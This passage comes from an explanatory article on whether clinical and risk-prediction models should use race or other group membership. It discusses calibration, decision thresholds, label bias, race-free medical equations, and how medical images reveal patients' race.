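- The race-neutral model left out race and ethnicity.
- The race-sensitive model included them and let their effect depend on the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model let them change the effect of every feature.
- The race-stratified models were split models.

Khor and colleagues checked calibration partly by its slope, which measures how fast actual risk rises as predicted risk rises and is ideally 1. The race-neutral model had a slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients, so it tended to overestimate risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimate it for high-risk ones. The race-sensitive model had a slope of 1.09 for Black patients.

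The more flexible models did worse. The interaction model's slope fell to 0.83 overall and to 0.58 for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, which means its predictions were too extreme. We would expect this from a model that fits noise, as that group had only 490 patients. The split models gave similar results.

The next table shows the errors each model would make if doctors closely monitored everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. A missed recurrence means a patient's cancer returned despite a predicted risk below 5%.

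| Group | Recurrences missed: race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Interaction | Split | Others flagged: race-neutral | Race-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

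Including race reduced the share of missed recurrences in every group except White patients, but the gap between the best and worst groups shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points. The largest gap between groups in the share of patients without a recurrence who were flagged grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points. The split models narrowed the gap in missed recurrences to 1.2 points but missed more recurrences overall (8.5% against 7.2%).

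These percentages represent small numbers of patients. Judging by each group's size and recurrence rate, the race-sensitive model caught about one more recurrence among Black patients, three more among Hispanic patients and five more among Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. It missed about ten more among White patients.

Khor and colleagues also calculated the net benefit, which combines both kinds of error in one number. A threshold of 5% implies that catching one recurrence is worth monitoring 19 patients unnecessarily. They scaled the results so that a perfect model would score 100%.

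| Group | Race-neutral | Race-sensitive | Monitor everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62.7% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Black | 72.5% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Hispanic | 65.2% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| All patients | 65.4% | 64.6% | 59.8% |

By this measure, adding race made the model slightly worse for Black patients, even though it improved their calibration. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone was better than using any of the four models. With so few recurrences, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, they weaken the case for the race-sensitive model, which Khor and colleagues favour because it did better on several measures of fairness.

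The source of the difference between groups is also less clear than in the breast cancer study. Khor and colleagues identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment, so they may have missed recurrences in patients who sought less care. They do not know how such errors would affect the comparison.

### Why most decisions stay the same

The main evidence that blindness does little harm comes from Coots and colleagues, who estimated how much patients gain or lose when blindness changes a decision. Their blind predictions were often far off. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. The losses were still small, which follows from how doctors should set a threshold.

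Let the benefit of treating someone who has the disease be 1, and let the cost of treating anyone, ill or not, be c. The expected value of treating a person with risk r is then

**r × 1 − c = r − c**

Treatment is worthwhile if a person's true risk, r, is greater than c, so the best threshold, t, equals c. If a model leads to the wrong decision for someone, the expected loss is the distance between r and the threshold, |r − t|.

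A blind model leads to a wrong decision only if the threshold lies between the person's true risk and the blind prediction. The loss therefore cannot be larger than the prediction error, and is usually smaller. The study's threshold for statins was 7.5%. Suppose a patient's true risk is 9% and the blind prediction is 7%. The patient wrongly goes without a statin, and the loss is 0.015. If the true risk is 20% and the blind prediction is 12%, the error is four times as large, but the patient gets a statin either way and loses nothing.

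The table shows the results for the three diseases. The last column is the gain from using race divided by the share of people whose decision changed, which gives their average distance from the threshold.

| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Gain from using race, per 10,000 people | Gain from the blind model over treating nobody, per 10,000 | Average distance from threshold |
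|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 388 | 1.0 point |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 11 | 0.16 points |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 1.76 | 158 | 0.35 points |

Using a race-blind model instead of no model brought a much larger gain than adding race to it. But if 50 million people used the heart disease calculator, even an average gain of 2 per 10,000 would be equivalent to treating 10,000 true cases without treating anyone unnecessarily.

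The argument depends on the same threshold being right for everyone. If one group benefits more from early treatment, its threshold should be lower, and using group membership in the decision could be worth more than these figures show. Coots and colleagues also note that their results might not hold if the difference between groups comes from label bias.

When treatment is rationed, the treatment threshold no longer matches the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. Suppose there are only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, although anyone above 7.5% would benefit. A patient whose true risk is 13% but whose risk under the group-blind model is 11% doesn't get statins. The prediction is 2 points too low, but the patient loses 5.5 points of expected benefit.

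When the model passes over a patient, someone else gets the treatment. If that person's true risk is 11%, they gain 3.5 points, so the net loss across both patients is 2 points. The harm to a group that the model passes over can therefore be much larger than the harm to the population. In the rationing example from Coots and colleagues, Black patients would gain 533 per 10,000 from the blind model and about 80 per 10,000 more from the model that uses race, an increase of 15%.

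For the same reason, it is hard to judge from the breast cancer results how much harm would follow. Kerlikowske and colleagues flagged a fixed share of women and did not work out the risk at which extra screening becomes worthwhile. The fall from 75.3% to 47.5% would matter a great deal if that risk were well below their cut-off, and much less if the two were close.

Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, also treat rationing separately. Their panel of 14 experts generally opposed using race in clinical models but accepted some exceptions. For decisions a doctor and patient make together, they consider using race justifiable if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter clinically, and not already captured by other available features. When a model is used to ration care, they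 also ask for a judgement about fairness, because the most accurate model may not distribute care fairly.

### Equations that have dropped race

Medical organisations have removed race from several widely used equations. One of them estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* that earlier versions raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. A result of 55 would become 64, above the usual cut-off of 60 for chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could delay diagnosis and access to a transplant.

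In 2021, a US task force recommended removing race from the equation for estimating kidney function, and the national transplant network required hospitals to use a race-free equation from July 2022. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026), the change corrected an overestimate of Black patients' kidney function. But Khor and colleagues cite studies in which removing race led to underestimates for Black patients compared with White patients. Both can be true if the old equation's estimates were too high for Black patients and the new one's are too low. An underestimate may help a patient who needs a transplant by making them eligible sooner.

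Outside the United States, removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function may have little effect on most people. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) compares the race-free equation with the 2009 one in 21,617 adults of six ethnic backgrounds in Amsterdam. The race-free equation gave lower estimates of kidney function for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants, and slightly more of them met the definition of kidney disease. But the two equations agreed almost perfectly on who had the disease, and estimates of heart risk were virtually identical. The study did not measure kidney function directly, so it does not show which equation is more accurate.

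A better measurement can sometimes replace race as a model input. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025) describes race-free equations that use cystatin C, another substance in the blood, alone or with creatinine. Khor and colleagues also point to cases where researchers replaced race with other features without losing accuracy for any group.

In 2023, European and American medical societies endorsed lung function equations that average over racial groups. The change helps some people and harms others, because a finding of worse lung function helps someone who is claiming compensation but hurts someone who has to prove that they are fit. Horsfall and colleagues review studies that estimated the consequences. Twice as many Black adults would qualify for compensation for lung damage, while the number of White adults who qualify would fall by a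 quarter. But more Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. In one study of surgeons' responses to hypothetical cases, the change cut the share of Black patients they would refer for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

The American Heart Association left race out of PREVENT, a set of equations for predicting heart disease and stroke that it released in 2023. The equations can instead use a measure of deprivation based on a person's postcode. The 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure uses PREVENT to help decide who gets treatment. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (2026) reports that the data behind the equations came from 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian.

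*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan et al., 2025) compared PREVENT with the equations it replaced, which used race, in 298,276 patients. The two ranked patients about equally well, but the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT was close to correct. PREVENT also has newer data and additional features, such as kidney function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race. But it shows that a good group-blind model can be more accurate for every group than an outdated group-aware one.

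Other evaluations have found errors that differ between groups. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, tested the equations on 542,848 members of a Californian health system. The table shows the predicted risk of heart disease or stroke divided by the observed rate for several groups. The full version of the equations adds a urine test and measures of blood sugar and deprivation.

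| Group | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| All Asian | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.91 |

The extra features improved the average for Asian adults but increased the errors for White adults and Pacific Islanders. This may be partly because most people had no blood sugar or urine test result.

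Adding a single "Asian" category would not solve the problem either. If a developer divided the basic predictions for all Asian adults by 1.18, the predictions would be right on average, but those for Korean adults would still be 18% too high, and those for Filipino adults would go from 6% too high to 10% too low. A group-aware model still averages over the differences within each group.

More worryingly, PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients in two large evaluations discussed in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026). In 2.5 million US veterans, it was fairly well calibrated overall, but recalibrating it only partly closed the gap for Black veterans. Among 406,230 patients at Duke University's health system, it also underestimated risk for people in the poorest areas and for those on Medicaid, the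 US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Adding race and social circumstances to the model made little difference.

That last result is surprising, since a term for race would normally correct a group's average error. Harris and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the problem is how PREVENT handles deaths from other causes. People who die of cancer or an overdose can no longer have a first heart attack, and PREVENT treats all such deaths as one category. The mix of causes varies between populations, so a correction that works in one may not work in others. Harris and colleagues also note that the Duke researchers calculated the observed rates with a method that overstates them where many people die of other causes, so some of the apparent underestimate may not be real.

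Some developers still choose to include race. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) presents a model for a population in which 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Its developers estimate that removing race would lower the prediction for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. The gap in event rates was about 15 points, so the other features accounted for most of it. The 3-point estimate comes from deleting race from the finished model. If the developers refitted the model without race, the other features could make up part of the difference for Black patients, but predictions for some White patients would probably become too high.

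## When the recorded label is biased, does adding the group help?

Studies like these usually score their models on recorded outcomes, so a model that scores better when race is added may not predict the true outcome better.

### The argument for including the group

The usual case for a group-aware model is that more information leads to better predictions. Manski's version runs roughly as follows:

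1. Clinicians choose whatever treatment is best for each patient.
2. They know the true risk of illness among patients with any given set of features.
3. An extra feature cannot make their decisions worse, because they can ignore it where it makes no difference.
4. Race helps to predict illness even when the other features are known.

Manski therefore argues that clinicians should use race, whatever the reason for its predictive power. A doctor can use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from genes and how much from a shared environment.

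The argument depends on the second premise, which label bias makes false. With enough data, a model learns the recorded risk, which may differ from the true risk. The third premise then fails in practice too, because training gives weight to features that predict illness and to features that only predict who gets diagnosed, since both help the model fit the records.

When Manski discusses biased labels, he quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and others. The guide advises developers to worry about the target of a prediction and not its inputs, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs. But the inputs affect how large the bias is.

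### One recording error, two answers

Suppose 1,000 people have identical features, with 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Group A has a true risk of 20% and complete records. Doctors fail to record 40% of the cases in group B. Whether adding the group to the model improves predictions for group B depends on that group's true risk, which nobody observes.

| | If B's true risk is 20% | If B's true risk is 40% |
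|---|---|---|
| B's recorded risk | 12% | 24% |
| Group-blind prediction for everyone | 18.4% | 20.8% |
| Group-aware prediction for B | 12% | 24% |
| Error of the blind model for B | 1.6 points too low | 19.2 points too low |
| Error of the aware model for B | 8 points too low | 16 points too low |

If the groups have the same true risk, the blind model is much more accurate than the aware model for group B, because group A's complete records raise its prediction. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the blind model correctly recommends treatment for everyone, while the aware model leaves out all of group B. The blind model is slightly less accurate for group A, whose predictions are 1.6 points too low.

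If group B's true risk is 40%, including group A's records lowers the blind model's prediction for group B, moving it further from the true risk. The aware model's prediction is still far too low for group B, but it is closer than the blind model's. With a treatment threshold of 22%, group B would be treated only under the aware model.

### The theorem

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result about adding any feature, or set of features, to a model trained on a biased label. Let X be the features that the model already uses, Z the extra feature, Y the true outcome and Y′ the recorded label. A simple model predicts the average of Y′ given X, and a full model predicts the average of Y′ given both X and Z. Write Ŷ for the full model's prediction, and measure error by the average squared distance from the *true* outcome. Theorem 1 is then

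**error of full model − error of simple model = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]**

The difference between the two variance terms is how much Z improves predictions of the recorded label. It is never negative, and developers can estimate it from their data. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions from the full model really have the outcome more often. This term depends on the true outcome, so developers cannot estimate it from the records alone.

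If the covariance is zero or negative, the simple model is at least as accurate as the full model, and strictly more accurate whenever their predictions differ. If the recorded label is the true outcome, the covariance equals the improvement in the first two terms. The right-hand side is then the negative of that improvement, so the full model is at least as accurate as the simple one and the usual argument holds.

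Corollary 1 gives a simpler test for a single feature whose effect on the full model's prediction is linear, with the same slope for everyone. Under this test, the feature should be left out if, among people with the same X, its average covariance with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its covariance with the recorded label.

Opposite signs are enough to make a feature harmful, but they are not necessary. For two groups with the same features, let d be the true gap in risk (B minus A), d′ the recorded gap, and p group B's share of the people. The theorem then reduces to

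**error of aware model − error of blind model = p × (1 − p) × d′ × (d′ − 2d)**

Adding the group makes predictions worse overall if the recorded gap has the wrong sign, or if it has the right sign but is more than twice the true gap. The groups' sizes affect how much more accurate the better model is, but not which model is better. In the example, with 40% of group B's cases unrecorded, the blind model is more accurate overall when group B's true risk is between about 14% and 33%, and the aware model is more accurate outside that range.

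Not every error in the label has this effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that adding features never hurts accuracy when the recorded label equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of the features. For a yes-or-no outcome, the flip formula gives a similar result when both groups have the same missed rate and the same false-positive rate, and these two rates add up to less than 100%. The recorded gap then has the right sign and is no larger than the true one, so the aware model is at least as accurate as the blind one, even if many labels are wrong.

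### Why the signs can differ

In the earlier example of two people with identical arrest records, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood had probably committed fewer offences but was more likely to be arrested again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with five variables: neighbourhood, and a person's offending and arrests in each of two periods. In the model, heavier policing and more offending both lead to more arrests.

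The paper's simulation scales every variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It sets the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, the effect of offending on arrests and the link between past and future offending all to 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending, the paper's formulas show that, among people with the same past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future offending. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of offending.

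Leaving neighbourhood out can be better even when neighbourhood affects crime. The rule about a gap more than twice as large as it should be also applies here. With these values, leaving neighbourhood out is better until its effect on offending reaches about 0.38, which is almost as large as its direct effect on arrests.

### Two case studies

The feature to leave out can be something other than race or sex. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' first case study compares two race-blind models using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicts rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The full model also uses whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

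The rearrests are real, but nobody knows who committed further offences, so the researchers simulated offending with the formula

P(offends again) = logistic(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρ × high-policing area)

The estimated risk for someone in a high-policing area depends on ρ, the assumed link between the area and offending. For a 30-year-old with one past arrest, the formula gives a risk of 31% outside such an area. Inside one, it gives 21% if ρ is −0.5 and 43% if ρ is 0.5.

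When ρ was negative, the simple model ranked people better by their simulated risk of offending. The full model did better only when ρ was sufficiently positive. The arrest data were the same throughout, so the choice between the models depended on an assumption about crime. The study provides no way to tell which value of ρ is realistic.

The second case study includes a measure of the outcome that matters. It uses the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released to compare two models that predict a patient's future medical spending. The full model uses 150 predictors, including race, sex, age and past spending. The simple model uses only the 128 that describe the patient's current health.

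Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Selecting patients with the simple model enrolled more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they considered. The 22 extra predictors in the larger model helped forecast who would cost more, and those patients were disproportionately White. But the simple model left out past spending, age and sex as well as race, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from leaving out race.

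### A test with a known bias

A later experiment avoids the problem of the unseen outcome by adding the bias deliberately. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then biased these scores by adding an average of up to 2.5 points for men and subtracting the same amount for women.

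They trained three kinds of model on the biased scores, none of which received gender as an input:

- One used 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations.
- One used text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document.
- A "kitchen sink" model used both.

The two models with embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately, but the model with only the 396 measures predicted the original scores most accurately, as we would expect from the theorem. The measures already covered almost everything the officers looked at, so the embeddings added little information about merit, but they contained information about gender, which helped to predict the bias. With the largest bias, the model that used only embeddings put almost no women in the top 20% of applicants.

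The setting favours the smaller model because the researchers built the measures around the officers' own criteria. In settings where nobody can list what matters as completely, leaving out features would also lose information about the true outcome.

### Biased features are a different problem

The same biased information can be a reason to include the group as an input when it is a feature, but to leave the group out when it is the label. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. A gender-blind model may still rely on the ratings, because they are informative for half of the staff, and so underestimate women's future sales. A model that takes gender as an input can learn to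 ignore the ratings for women.

This works because the firm measures sales correctly. If it predicted the managers' ratings instead, a gender-aware model would learn to give every woman the lowest score, while a blind model would at least average women's ratings with those of men who had similar sales.

Zink and colleagues' study of family history fits the first version of the example, provided its cancer records are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel draw the same distinction. They think errors in features are statistically straightforward to handle when the label is accurate, but they see no perfect solution to label bias.

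### Emergency admissions

A recent hospital study shows how hard it can be to tell which situation one is in. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used data from 376,211 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The researchers trained neural networks to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient from the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, means of arrival and a nurse's rating of urgency. One version also used race. They trained each version 50 times to reduce the effect of chance.

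The model's overall accuracy was 76.75% whether or not it included race. The table shows the results within each group. Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients the model flagged, and specificity is the share of other patients it did not flag.

| Group | Admitted | Average change in predicted risk from adding race | Sensitivity without race | With race | Specificity without race | With race |
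|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.904 | 0.916 |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |

Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data, adding race made the model miss about 735 more admissions but wrongly flag about 774 fewer patients. These two changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

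Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model that uses race may underestimate Black and Hispanic patients' need for admission. This would happen if doctors send these patients home too often. The label records the hospital's decision rather than the patient's need, so a group-aware model would learn each group's rate of wrongful discharge.

Research on emergency care gives some support to this reading. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* covers 297,355 visits. After adjustment, the odds of going to the area for the most urgent cases were 0.76 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 0.87 times as high for Hispanic patients. Among the complaints studied, the difference appeared only for subjective ones, such as pain or breathlessness, and not where staff could rely on a measurement or a fixed protocol. This suggests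 a difference in judgement more than in illness. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Hospitalization and Clinical Outcomes* found that, among emergency patients with confirmed COVID-19, the odds of admission were about half as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients.

The urgency rating is also one of the model's inputs. If nurses underrate Black patients, Black patients with a given rating should be sicker than White patients with the same rating. If the admission label were accurate, we would then expect adding race to the model to raise Black patients' predictions, but it lowered them. This is weak evidence for biased admissions, because a real difference between the groups in some unrecorded feature could outweigh the effect of the underrating.

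The fall in sensitivity could also occur without bias, if fewer members of the group are at high risk. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and flags anyone whose risk of needing admission is above 50%. One group has 100 patients with a risk of 60% and 100 with a risk of 30%. Of the 90 who need admission, the model flags 60, or 67%. Another group has 50 patients at 60% and 150 at 30%. Of the 75 who need admission, it flags 30, or 40%.

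Black and Hispanic patients might truly need admission less often than White patients with the same recorded features. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* notes that emergency departments often serve people with little access to other care, particularly people from ethnic minorities, and some of them may come with milder problems. The blind model would then overestimate risk for Black and Hispanic patients, and adding race would correct it. The numbers also fit this account. If adding race led to no Black patients being newly flagged, about 49% of those the model stopped flagging were admitted, which is what we would expect from a well-calibrated model with a cut-off of 50%.

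A similar change can occur when the label comes from a lab test rather than doctors' judgement, as in Anderson and colleagues' study of urinary infections, which used urine cultures. The gap in sensitivity between Black and other children was 0.44 for the calculator that included race and 0.14 for the one that didn't, though these estimates are imprecise and the calculators also differed in other features.

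The changes largely disappeared when Licoppe and colleagues shuffled the race labels, so they come from race. They persisted when the data were resampled to make the groups equal in size. But neither test shows whether the admissions were right, because both use the same recorded admissions as labels.

I think the evidence of biased triage is strong enough to make the fall in sensitivity a concern, but not to show that the race-aware model is worse. Even a small bias could make it worse, however. Adding race lowered Black patients' predictions by 3.1 points on average, so the blind model's average prediction for them is closer to their average need if that need exceeds their recorded admission rate by more than about 1.6 points. That would happen if the hospital wrongly sent home roughly 5% of the Black patients who needed a bed and admitted nobody unnecessarily.

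### What one has to assume

Adding the group improves overall accuracy if the true gap between groups, among people with the same features, is in the same direction as the recorded gap and more than half as large. The records show only the recorded gap, so a developer has to judge the true gap before deciding whether to add the group.

The number of cases the records miss is often easier to think about. The next table uses the same invented groups, with recorded risks of 20% for group A and 12% for group B. It assumes that group A's records are complete, group B's records contain no false positives, and group B makes up a fifth of the people. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across both groups.

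| Share of B's cases missed | B's true risk | Typical error, group-blind | Typical error, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 3.2 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 13.3% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 16% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 24% | 2.9 | 5.4 |

A developer should include group membership in the model if they believe doctors miss fewer than 25% of group B's cases, and leave it out if they believe doctors miss more. They only need to judge whether the share is above or below 25%, not estimate it precisely.

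Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest several ways to inform that judgement. Developers may be able to collect the true outcome for a small sample, which could be too small to train a model but large enough to compare two models. Otherwise, they can simulate the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions, as in the study of arrests, and check whether the choice of model changes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) also recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis when developers cannot avoid a proxy label.

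Evidence from outside the dataset can help show how biased a label is. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research suggesting that arrests for violent crime, unlike arrests for drug crime, may not suffer from substantial racial bias. Including race might therefore be reasonable in a model that predicts violent rearrest but harmful in one that predicts rearrest for any offence.

Sometimes knowing the direction of the label errors is enough to tell that adding the group helps. If a group already has the higher recorded risk, and the only errors are missed cases in that group, its true risk must be even higher. The group-aware model is then more accurate than the group-blind one, however many cases are missing. Black women's higher recorded rate of advanced breast cancer in Kerlikowske and colleagues' study would be an example if the registries had missed some of their cases and none of other women's.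 A group's higher arrest rate would not be an example, because heavier policing can inflate it.

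## Images and other inputs that reveal the group

Leaving the group out of a model's inputs makes little difference if the remaining features reveal it. For example, a model can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost every time, so an X-ray model does not need a separate record of it.

### When the features identify the group

The averaging identity implies that the better the features identify someone's group, the closer the blind prediction comes to that group's own risk. If the two groups' risks are 10% and 20%, and the features leave a 1% chance that a person belongs to the other group, the blind prediction is off by 0.1 percentage points. If the features identify the group with certainty, the blind prediction equals the group-aware one, as in the no-overlap case of Theorem 1.

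When the inputs reveal the group, the blind model also reproduces any bias in that group's labels. In the earlier example, where doctors miss 40% of group B's cases, the blind model predicted a 16% risk for patients whose true risk was 20%. If the features had identified members of group B with 99% certainty, it would have predicted 12.1% for them, close to their recorded risk of 12%. A developer who wants a blind model because they distrust group B's records therefore cannot get one just by withholding the group.

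Researchers usually measure separability by training a model to predict the group and reporting its AUC. Even when the AUC is high, it can be uncertain whether a member of a small group belongs to that group. In one set of chest X-rays, 22.6% of the images came from non-White patients, and a model trained by Jones and colleagues distinguished them from White patients' images with an AUC of 0.95. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a typical non-White patient's X-ray implies only about an 82% chance that the patient is non-White. A group-blind model's prediction for that patient would then give about 18% of the weight to White patients' risk.

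### Reading race from medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.81 for mammograms.

The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to predict race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and they usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that it might be impossible to make an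 imaging model "colorblind" by removing the features that reveal race.

Later work found some of the clues that reveal race in chest X-rays. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can identify race from the shades of grey in an image, without information about where they appear. It can, according to a summary in Sutariya and Petersen (2026), *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) suggests that the way staff take the X-ray, such as the patient's position, may also help reveal race.

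Race is much harder to read from some other images. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from one health system and tested them at another. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. When they changed the mix of patients in the training data to vary how closely race was tied to age or sex, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. How well a network can tell groups apart therefore depends on who is in the dataset as well as on the type of image.

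Jones and colleagues measured it for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute:

| Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Skin conditions | – | – | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

### Mislabelling one group's images

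Jones and colleagues then tested whether biased labels harm a model more when groups are easier to tell apart. For each combination, they chose one group (women, older people, non-White patients or people with darker skin) and changed 25% of its positive training labels to negative. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them against the original labels.

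Where separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy for either group. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected. In the comparison by sex in the MIMIC data, however, men also lost accuracy, although their labels were unchanged. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model learned a separate rule for each sex, and so had fewer images for learning the rule for men.

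The averaging identity predicts this pattern. In the skin lesion data, women accounted for about 37% of the positive images, so relabelling a quarter of those images as negative hid about 9% of all positives. A model that cannot recognise sex learns that 9% shortage of positives for everyone, while one that can recognise sex learns a 25% shortage for women and none for men.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because every combination above 0.9 uses chest X-rays. Most patients in those datasets had a positive label, so changing a quarter of the positives mislabelled 16% to 24% of the chosen group's images. In the skin and retina datasets, the same change mislabelled only 3% to 8%. The chest X-ray datasets were also many times larger, which makes small losses easier to detect.

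Accuracy also may not reflect the damage. If a model labels people as ill when their predicted risk is above 50%, lowering a prediction from 90% to 68% doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it could matter to a doctor who uses the risk itself.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided the first problem by using the same images and task throughout. Their models classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. The separable groups were images from three manufacturers' machines, which a network could tell apart perfectly. For comparison, the researchers divided the images into three random groups, which no network could tell apart. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense.

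The researchers set each model's cut-off so that it would wrongly flag 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set as dense. They did this with both correct and biased validation labels. The table shows the share of truly dense images in the mislabelled group that each model identified.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong training labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
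|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

With correct validation labels, only the separable minorities lost much. Wrong labels for Hologic images lowered those images' scores too, but Hologic images made up most of the validation set, so the cut-off also fell. With biased validation labels, dense images that the model flagged correctly counted as false alarms, so the cut-off rose and the model missed almost half of the dense Hologic images.

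When the random third had biased labels in both sets, all three thirds fell to about 0.83. Comparing the groups would therefore have revealed no problem, even though the model had become worse for all of them. The groups were machines rather than people, but the arithmetic should be the same for any groups that a network can tell apart equally well.

### Removing the group from inside the model

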